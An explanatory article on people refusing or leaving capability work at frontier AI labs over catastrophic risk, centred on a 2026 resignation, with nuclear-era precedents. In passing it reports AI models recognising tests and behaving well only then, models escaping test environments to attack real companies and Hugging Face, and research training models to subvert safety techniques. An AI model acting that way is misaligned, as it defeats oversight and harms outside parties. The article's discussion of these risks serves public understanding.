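# Refusing capability work at AI labs because of catastrophic risk

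## What counts as capability work, and why refuse it?

Some people who build artificial intelligence, or who could, refuse to help make the most advanced systems more powerful because they are worried about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm of similar scale. Some turn down jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others take a job there on condition that they work only on safety, and a few resign. The risks of extinction and permanent loss of control are also called existential risks.

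Capability work is research, engineering or business work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring more powerful ones sooner. Safety work mainly aims to make AI systems controllable, understandable or less dangerous.

### How a frontier model is made

Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are neural networks, large webs of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers run examples through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, the training software adjusts the connection strengths (the "weights") slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can do things that nobody programmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

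The first large stage is pretraining. Developers collect and filter huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and the network learns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a frontier run already costs about $500 million in computing alone. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* is one job that advances this stage. The engineer keeps the company's big training runs going, tracks down faults in anything from the hardware to the learning process, and runs experiments to make training more efficient.

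Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour and skills. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects what human raters prefer, and for mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers also train models to work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, and those models perform better with more computing time per question. A team at Anthropic builds practice environments for this stage, in which models learn to carry out long, difficult tasks despite ambiguity and interruptions.

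A lab can strengthen a model at either stage by scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute"), usually with more data. It can also find better methods, so that the same compute yields a better model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and the yearly gain from algorithmic improvement at between twofold and sixfold. Because the two multiply, a lab that keeps up with both trends trains each year as if it had ten to thirty times the compute of the year before. Anthropic wants a research engineer on its Pretraining team to do algorithmic work on model architecture (the layout of the network), data processing and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights).

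### Which jobs are capability work

Capability work includes all the jobs above and many that involve no research, because revenue and investment pay for compute. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies speed progress towards the systems they are trying to build, either directly or by selling products and attracting investors.

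Some roles advance AI capabilities more than others. When 80,000 Hours revised its guide in August 2024, it judged that scaling contributes most, that architecture, algorithms and data quality may also contribute substantially, and that fine-tuning and applications contribute least, because the next generation of models would depend more on scale. That ranking is now dated, since gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Someone using the 2024 ranking to decide which jobs to avoid would underestimate how much building reinforcement learning environments for post-training advances capabilities.

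Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a representative safety job. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to act on acceptable values, including in situations its makers did not foresee. One of the job's sample projects is to train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how often they succeed. Other safety work includes interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, security work that protects model weights from theft, and writing the rules under which a company releases a new system. A person in a safety-only role does this kind of work at a lab and declines capability work. The boundary can be hard to draw. For example, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* is a job on processes meant to enhance models' "capabilities, alignment, and safety" together.

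Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most work; people with "short timelines" expect this within a few years. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems. In its full form, an AI system would design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this full form as possible but not yet achieved.

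### The basic case for refusal

The reasoning behind refusal has four steps.

1. Future AI systems may be catastrophic. If a system is more capable than the people who train it and its aims differ from theirs, they may be unable to correct or stop it. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further: humans who build models more capable than themselves have by definition lost the ability to impose their will on them. The case for refusal needs only a serious chance of disaster, and many who accept it put the chance well below one half.

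2. No one yet knows how to make such systems safe. Training can reward good behaviour only in the situations that trainers provide, and Pachocki concedes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how a model will carry those lessons into new ones. Developers therefore depend on watching what models do. OpenAI's main method is to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

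3. Faster progress leaves less time to learn. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions on capability jobs, illustrates this with a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it. Suppose humanity would have five years between the arrival of such AI and disaster. At a steady rate of work, those five years cover half the problem. The other half needs ten years of work beforehand, and if human-level AI comes any sooner than that, the problem is still unsolved when time runs out.

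4. So speeding up progress adds risk. Capability work speeds progress, and whoever does it makes catastrophe somewhat more likely. 80,000 Hours offers a rule of thumb to match: while nobody has worked out how to create such AI safely, do not take work if speeding its arrival is a primary effect.

These steps concern the field as a whole. To refuse a particular job because of them, a person must also judge that the job speeds up capabilities and that its benefits don't make up for the harm. Informed people disagree about this. 80,000 Hours calls the simple argument "very powerful" but not always decisive. It asked 22 people to contribute to the anonymous collection, and 11 answered. One recommended a flat rule against advancing capabilities, and said that anyone who must do so should keep the work secret. Another thought that people in effective altruism, a movement that has supplied many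 AI safety researchers, generally worry too much about speeding up capabilities.

### Forms of refusal

Refusal comes in degrees. A mild form is to join a frontier lab in a safety-only role. The lab gains a skilled employee, and perhaps some credibility, but no extra help making its models more capable. One 80,000 Hours contributor advises applicants to ask about such roles rather than assume they must choose between a pure capability job and no job.

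An employee can also decline one project and carry on with the rest of the job. For instance, an engineer on a post-training team might ask not to work on making models better at AI research. This kind of refusal is probably the least visible from outside, since it may be a single conversation with a manager.

Withholding a capability insight is harder for a researcher, because the work is already done and staying silent means giving up the credit. Such an insight is a finding, often a by-product of safety work, that could help others build stronger AI. The researcher may leave it out of a paper, tell only a few trusted colleagues, or tell nobody. One of the anonymous contributors wrote, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," and said a responsible person should not publish capability advances, release models openly or draw attention to useful techniques.

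One way to refuse capability work is to turn down a lab's offer or never apply. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, nonprofit research organisations and academic groups among the alternatives, and "Closed is cooperating" would also accept a company that does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and keeps its research private.

Resigning is the strongest form of refusal. The person gives up their job and usually a pay package that rewards staying, which is why people in the industry speak of "golden handcuffs". Until May 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. This order is rough, though, because someone with no prospect of an offer gives up little by never applying, and an employee who declines a central project may lose their career over it.

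Someone who refuses capability work because of catastrophic risk objects to making the system more powerful, whoever the customer is. This differs from an engineer's refusal of a military or surveillance contract, which is based on what a particular customer will do with the system.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Labs now use AI for a growing share of their own research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Humans still choose the goals. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

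The effect on the pace of progress is harder to measure, but several people close to the work think it is already large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined Anthropic's progress in November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

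*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) suggests that full automation is some way off. Owen and Bye gave recent models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. That is compatible with METR's estimate. As Anthropic points out, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models are already good at that.

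For anyone who accepts the basic case, AI that speeds up AI research matters to its third step because it leaves less time for safety research. It can also speed up safety research. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

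Senior people at the labs have also changed what they say in public. Amodei's essay, which took up the language of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay's sequel, that Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence",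 meaning AI far beyond human ability. Hubinger was defending Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just announced that he was leaving Anthropic.

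## Who has refused, and on what grounds?

Most of the people who have publicly left a frontier lab over AI risk studied safety, worked on policy or reported on the dangers of new models, and they left because they thought the company was neglecting that work. It is harder to find people who quit a job making AI more powerful because they thought the job itself was dangerous. Jacob Coxon is the clearest recent example.

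### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether rather than joining a rival or a safety team.

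Reports differ on the date of the resignation post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives Monday (September 7). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and The Next Web give Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* gives "late Tuesday". Harici, a Turkish news site, dates the post September 9. It most likely went up late on Tuesday, September 8 in the United States, when it was already Wednesday in Turkey.

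"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. This is known as the race argument, which holds that a careful lab must stay at the front because less careful ones would otherwise lead. Coxon had worked under that argument but no longer accepted it as a reason to continue.

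Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, was mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He told the *Wall Street Journal* that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, and that people inside the labs commonly talk of "crunch time" and "endgame", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

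In Axios' *Scoop*, an interview the day after the post, Coxon said he reached his breaking point because of the pressure to win combined with models that were getting harder to monitor. He said models can now detect when they are being tested, which is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That weakens a lab's main evidence of safety, since a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

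In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. When he said that "neither company is acting responsibly", he meant that taking part in the race was itself irresponsible, not that Anthropic had broken its own rules. He did expect the race to wear those rules down: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He added that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. The Next Web understood him to mean that the safety work at both companies is real but inadequate given the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. His criticism of OpenAI draws on more than two years there, while his criticism of Anthropic is mostly a prediction based on its incentives and four months of watching it.

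His departure cost him money. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity vests and they can keep it, and Coxon left after four. The company had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing, and Nolan reports a possible valuation approaching $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. His lack of shares answers a common suspicion that talk of doom is marketing, because he gains nothing if alarming claims make the company look powerful. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years first and had presumably kept their vested stock.

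Coxon also urged AI researchers, including his former colleagues, to think twice about their work and suggested that they use "this moment to call for different conditions". This would allow them to stay at a lab and bargain over how it works. Fortune (2026) complained that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Three Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10% within a decade in a reply that began "Jacob is correct". Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

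Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote the longest reply that Nolan quotes and said it was a personal view. Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align the systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, Marks pointed to recent cases in which models from several developers had hacked out of test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to.

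Coxon's colleagues accepted his description of the danger but made a different choice. The Next Web attributes the split to the race argument, which Coxon no longer considered a good enough reason to keep working there, though Hubinger did. Their jobs also matter, because the lab loses capability work when a pretraining researcher leaves and safety work when the head of alignment science leaves. Two people with the same estimate of the risk could therefore reasonably choose differently, provided the safety work is useful and does not mainly help the lab build faster.

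In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the replies more shocking than the resignation. Former employees had warned of catastrophe before, but here a senior employee was agreeing and going back to work the next day at the company that might cause it.

### People who left safety jobs

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, including how the company and governments should handle advanced AI. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

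Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI then asked departing staff to sign, because he wanted to stay free to speak. He risked losing vested equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, whereas Coxon gave up shares that had not yet vested. Kokotajlo was still bound by a separate duty to protect confidential information. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) brought the terms to wide attention in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped them the same month.

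Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what could be published. By his account, about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety, and only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had planned it together, and said people were "individually giving up".

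David Robinson also worked on safety, leading transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He says he led the writing of the safety reports published with the company's major launches, 12 of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. Business Insider first reported his exit, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

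Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the example of OpenAI models that escaped a secure testing space in the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Trial and error can improve a product whose failures are small, but it works badly if one failure could be irreversible.

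As an alternative, Robinson pointed to nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He blamed the sprint from one launch to the next and did not accuse his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working, of bad faith.

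OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed its safety tests. This is some evidence that the company's checks can stop a release, but it only partly answers Robinson, because a lab that relies on catching dangerous models after building them has to catch every one.

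Several other safety staff have left with similar complaints. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, covered the best known of them, Jan Leike. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reports that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, left OpenAI after nearly three and a half years. She was prompted by the exit of Miles Brundage, a close colleague whose team the company then dissolved.

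Mrinank Sharma gave broader reasons for leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", and according to Tech Brew (2026), the warning covered crises beyond AI. Sharma also wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry.

These people refused to go on working for a company whose conduct they distrusted. Their jobs did not involve making AI more powerful, so they were not refusing capability work. Kokotajlo, Robinson and Campbell might in principle have stayed at a more careful lab. Coxon's position is partly like theirs, since he also spoke of "different conditions", but the work he gave up was capability work.

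### Leaving a lab and building elsewhere

Some people leave labs over safety and then build AI themselves. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started their company in 2021, presenting it as the more responsible one. Coxon later resigned from Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should have, and within weeks co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose stated goal is to build superintelligence safely. Both exits rested on worries about catastrophic risk, but the founders objected to who was building advanced AI and how, and did not refuse capability work.

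Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, is harder to classify as a refuser. He left Google, a company building advanced AI, in May 2023, but the reason he gave was to speak freely about the dangers, and he did not ask others to quit as a strike leader would. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

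Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. The others are Hinton's exit, the departures of Sutskever and Leike, Sharma's resignation and an open letter in July 2026. Coxon's is the only clear case among the five of someone giving up a job training more powerful models and citing catastrophic risk as the reason.

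Some well-publicised resignations had nothing to do with extinction or loss of control. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, left in March 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI a month earlier because ChatGPT was going to carry advertising. A list of "AI safety resignations" that includes them will overstate how many people have refused because of catastrophic risk.

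### Staying and signing

Far more people share the worry than leave over it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter on Lichtenberg's list. In September, Nolan put the number at more than 1,300.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

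The signatories asked for the means to arrange a slowdown later, not for a slowdown now, and only for AI development that AI systems themselves carry out. None of them promised to stop working, decline a project or leave if the government did nothing. These limits help explain why people who direct capability research could sign, including Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief scientist and chief research officer of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Dario Amodei also signed, as did leading safety researchers such as Chris Olah of Anthropic, Anca Dragan of Google, and Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic.

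Some signatories added personal comments, and a few were as alarmed as Coxon. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that survival depends on coordination. Matthew Rahtz, who had evaluated AI capabilities at Google for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

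Some signatories had reasons other than extinction. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about assurances on governance, safety and whether the technology serves the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not an American, presented a US-backed effort as protecting liberty. People who signed wanted the option of a slower pace, but they did not necessarily consider their own work dangerous.

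The letter's argument is close to the basic case for refusal but reaches a different conclusion. Gao and Coxon agree that the race is dangerous and that the labs are caught in it. Gao concludes that a person should push for a collective agreement, while Coxon concluded that he should stop taking part and push from outside. Someone could do both by signing the letter and then resigning.

The worry seems to have been common well before 2026. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Nolan, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate. If estimates that high were enough to make people refuse, there would probably have been many more visible refusals. Either most of those researchers do not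 think their own work adds to the risk, or they think something outweighs it.

### What the public record misses

The known cases are a minimum and probably a badly skewed sample. A researcher who turns down an offer from a frontier lab usually tells the recruiter and perhaps a few friends. Someone who never applies leaves no record. When an engineer moves from a pretraining team to a safety team in the same company, the only record may be a new job title. There may be many such people, but news reports cannot show how many.

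Resignations can also be quiet. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left without a public announcement less than a year after joining. Her exit became public the following month, when the *Financial Times* reported it in *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. An ordinary engineer's exit may never become public. The report came amid a run of departures by safety researchers, but that timing does not establish why Bakalar left.

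Legal terms can keep a person's reasons private even when the departure is public. Before OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, a former employee who had signed could not openly criticise the company. One person who left in that period, when asked why, answered "no comment". The reason could have been a dispute over catastrophic risk or an ordinary change of job. Kokotajlo's testimony is valuable partly because he refused to sign, but for the same reason it may not be typical of the others who left. He said he could not speak to the reasons behind all the resignations.

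Safety staff are probably overrepresented among those who explain their refusal publicly, because much of their work is writing and arguing about risk, and the public expects them to have views on it. A training infrastructure specialist who leaves over the same risk may have no following and no habit of writing essays, and may say only that it was time for a change. Public letters may also overstate how much the risk mattered, since people leave jobs for several reasons at once and a letter tends to give the most serious one.

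The attention a refusal gets is a poor guide to its importance. Lichtenberg reports that Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views in 2024, Sharma's about 1 million in two days, and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Yet Leike and Sharma had more senior or more directly relevant safety jobs, and Leike's message was nearly identical to Coxon's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since Coxon posted after Americans had turned against data centres, and to repetition, which can by itself make a belief seem more plausible. Newspapers might never have covered a researcher who gave up a pretraining job for the same reasons in 2023 and posted about it to a few hundred followers.

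## What happened when scientists left weapons research?

Jacob Coxon left work he considered dangerous while colleagues who shared his worry stayed. Physicists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, faced a similar choice during the Second World War. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left at the end of 1944, about seven months before the first test. A few others refused to join the project. In the 1980s, thousands of American scientists refused money for missile defence research. Writers on the conscience of AI researchers often cite these cases as precedents.

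### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Rotblat explained why he left in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published a long extract as *Rotblat Account*.

Joseph Rotblat had the idea of an atomic bomb earlier than most. His experiments in Poland at the start of 1939 showed that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons can split more atoms, and he calculated that the chain reaction could take less than a microsecond, causing a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he said he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he believed scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When Germany overran Poland in September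 1939, he decided to work on the bomb so that nobody would use it. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation would deter him.

Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool under the British physicist James Chadwick, whose team moved to Los Alamos in 1943. Its members had to be British citizens, but Rotblat would not give up his Polish citizenship because he planned to return to Poland after the war and rebuild science teaching. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made an exception for him, and he arrived in January 1944.

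By his account, Rotblat soon doubted that he should be there. He saw that the American project took an enormous effort even though bombing had not touched American industry, and he concluded that Germany was unlikely to match it. In March 1944, over dinner at Chadwick's house, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr talked to Rotblat about the nuclear arms race he foresaw between East and West. Rotblat kept working because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave.

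Groves's remark probably mattered less to Rotblat than the news from Germany. In a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), the historian Stan Norris pointed out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months after the dinner, but asked to leave within days of hearing about the German project. He had accepted bomb work for one reason, and he left when that reason disappeared. He never concluded that such work was always wrong, and wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

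When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. It alleged that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. One true detail was that Rotblat had been meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The dossier also gave dates for conversations that had never happened, and Rotblat could easily disprove them. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the way to New York, and he never got it back.

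Rotblat also described why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity, since they wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait longer because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer in the race to build a bomb, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat wrote that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

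Rotblat's colleagues may not have known, as he did, that Germany could never have the bomb. Wilkie and Connor wrote in a 1995 newspaper profile that the other atomic scientists did know when he left, but Rotblat told Maurizi, in *Il mio no all'atomica*, that the information was confidential and the others did not have it. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists had learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they seem to have made no great effort to alert the Americans. Ignorance does not fully explain why the scientists stayed, though. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos questioned their work when Germany was plainly losing and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Rotblat recalled in *The Early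 Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, that the project continued at the same pace after Hitler's defeat.

Andrew Brown, a biographer of Rotblat, argues that the Manhattan Project partly pushed Rotblat out. As Wellerstein explains, French scientists attached to the project wanted to return to Paris to see their former chief, a known Communist, and Groves feared that secrets would spread. It suited Chadwick to remove anyone in the British team who was not British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Rotblat once cautioned that his account of leaving omitted "extraneous personal elements" that might still matter. Brown also notes that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme. Wellerstein still thinks Rotblat's convictions were sincere.

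Rotblat's career survived. He stopped working on nuclear weapons, turned to the medical uses of radiation and spent the rest of his academic life at a medical college and hospital. His departure made little difference to the bomb. Martin Underwood, in an article reposted in Philosophy of Science Portal's *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008), judges that Rotblat had made no significant contribution at Los Alamos. He apparently did not explain publicly why he had left until 1985, so his example could not persuade anyone at the time. His influence came later, through the Pugwash Conferences, which he helped to found and where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences.

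### Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Sweden, refused before doing any bomb work. She and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out the first theoretical explanation of nuclear fission. In 1943 she declined an invitation to join the British team at Los Alamos, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Practical Apologetics (2026), a personal website, calls this "the absolute refusal". Refusing kept her in Stockholm, where she had little equipment and few collaborators. The project already had Frisch, who understood fission as well as she did.

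Franco Rasetti, one of Enrico Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome, moved to Laval University in Quebec in 1939. He declined on moral grounds to join the Allied nuclear team in Montreal, which continued without him. While Fermi built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project, Rasetti gave up a place at the centre of his field. He kept a university post but turned more and more to other subjects and became an authority on trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals.

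Neither Meitner nor Rasetti needed the news from Germany to decide. Their objection was to making the weapon, whoever else might be making one.

### Norbert Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), refused to share work he had already done. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his wartime research had military uses. A guided missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for a government committee. The *Atlantic Monthly* published Wiener's reply in January 1947, according to Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*.

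In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) described the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but he wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that spreading knowledge about a weapon makes it practically certain that someone will use it. Guided missiles, he thought, could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He did not want to take part in such killing, so he had to consider who received his ideas.

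This was awkward, because the same letter attacked wartime secrecy and warned that it would eventually kill science. He admitted that censoring his own ideas might sound arbitrary, but wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He also admitted that the refusal was a formality, because the company could get the paper from the government. He made a more serious commitment about future work, saying he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". The physicist Leo Szilard had tried before the war to keep fission results secret for similar reasons.

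The refusal did Wiener little harm, and American missile development continued. In *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called it "an honorable act", especially when most scientists were enjoying public esteem and higher salaries. But he thought its usefulness was limited, as Wiener recognised. He added that some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but more consistent logic. Wiener published the letter, instead of simply not answering the company, mainly to get other scientists thinking before they received a similar request.

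### The boycott of Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 its officials began recruiting university researchers. They received about 3,000 inquiries and called the academic response "immediate and overwhelming". Many academics disagreed. Physics Today reported that July that a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, David Wright, and a graduate student there, Lisbeth Gronlund, had started a campaign against taking SDI money. Physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar campaign, and the two soon merged.

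The signatories called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". According to the text published by the American Physical Society (APS), they argued that a researcher who took part would lend a university's name to a programme "of dubious scientific validity" at a time when the government wanted prestigious institutions involved to help win over Congress. They therefore pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to drop the programme.

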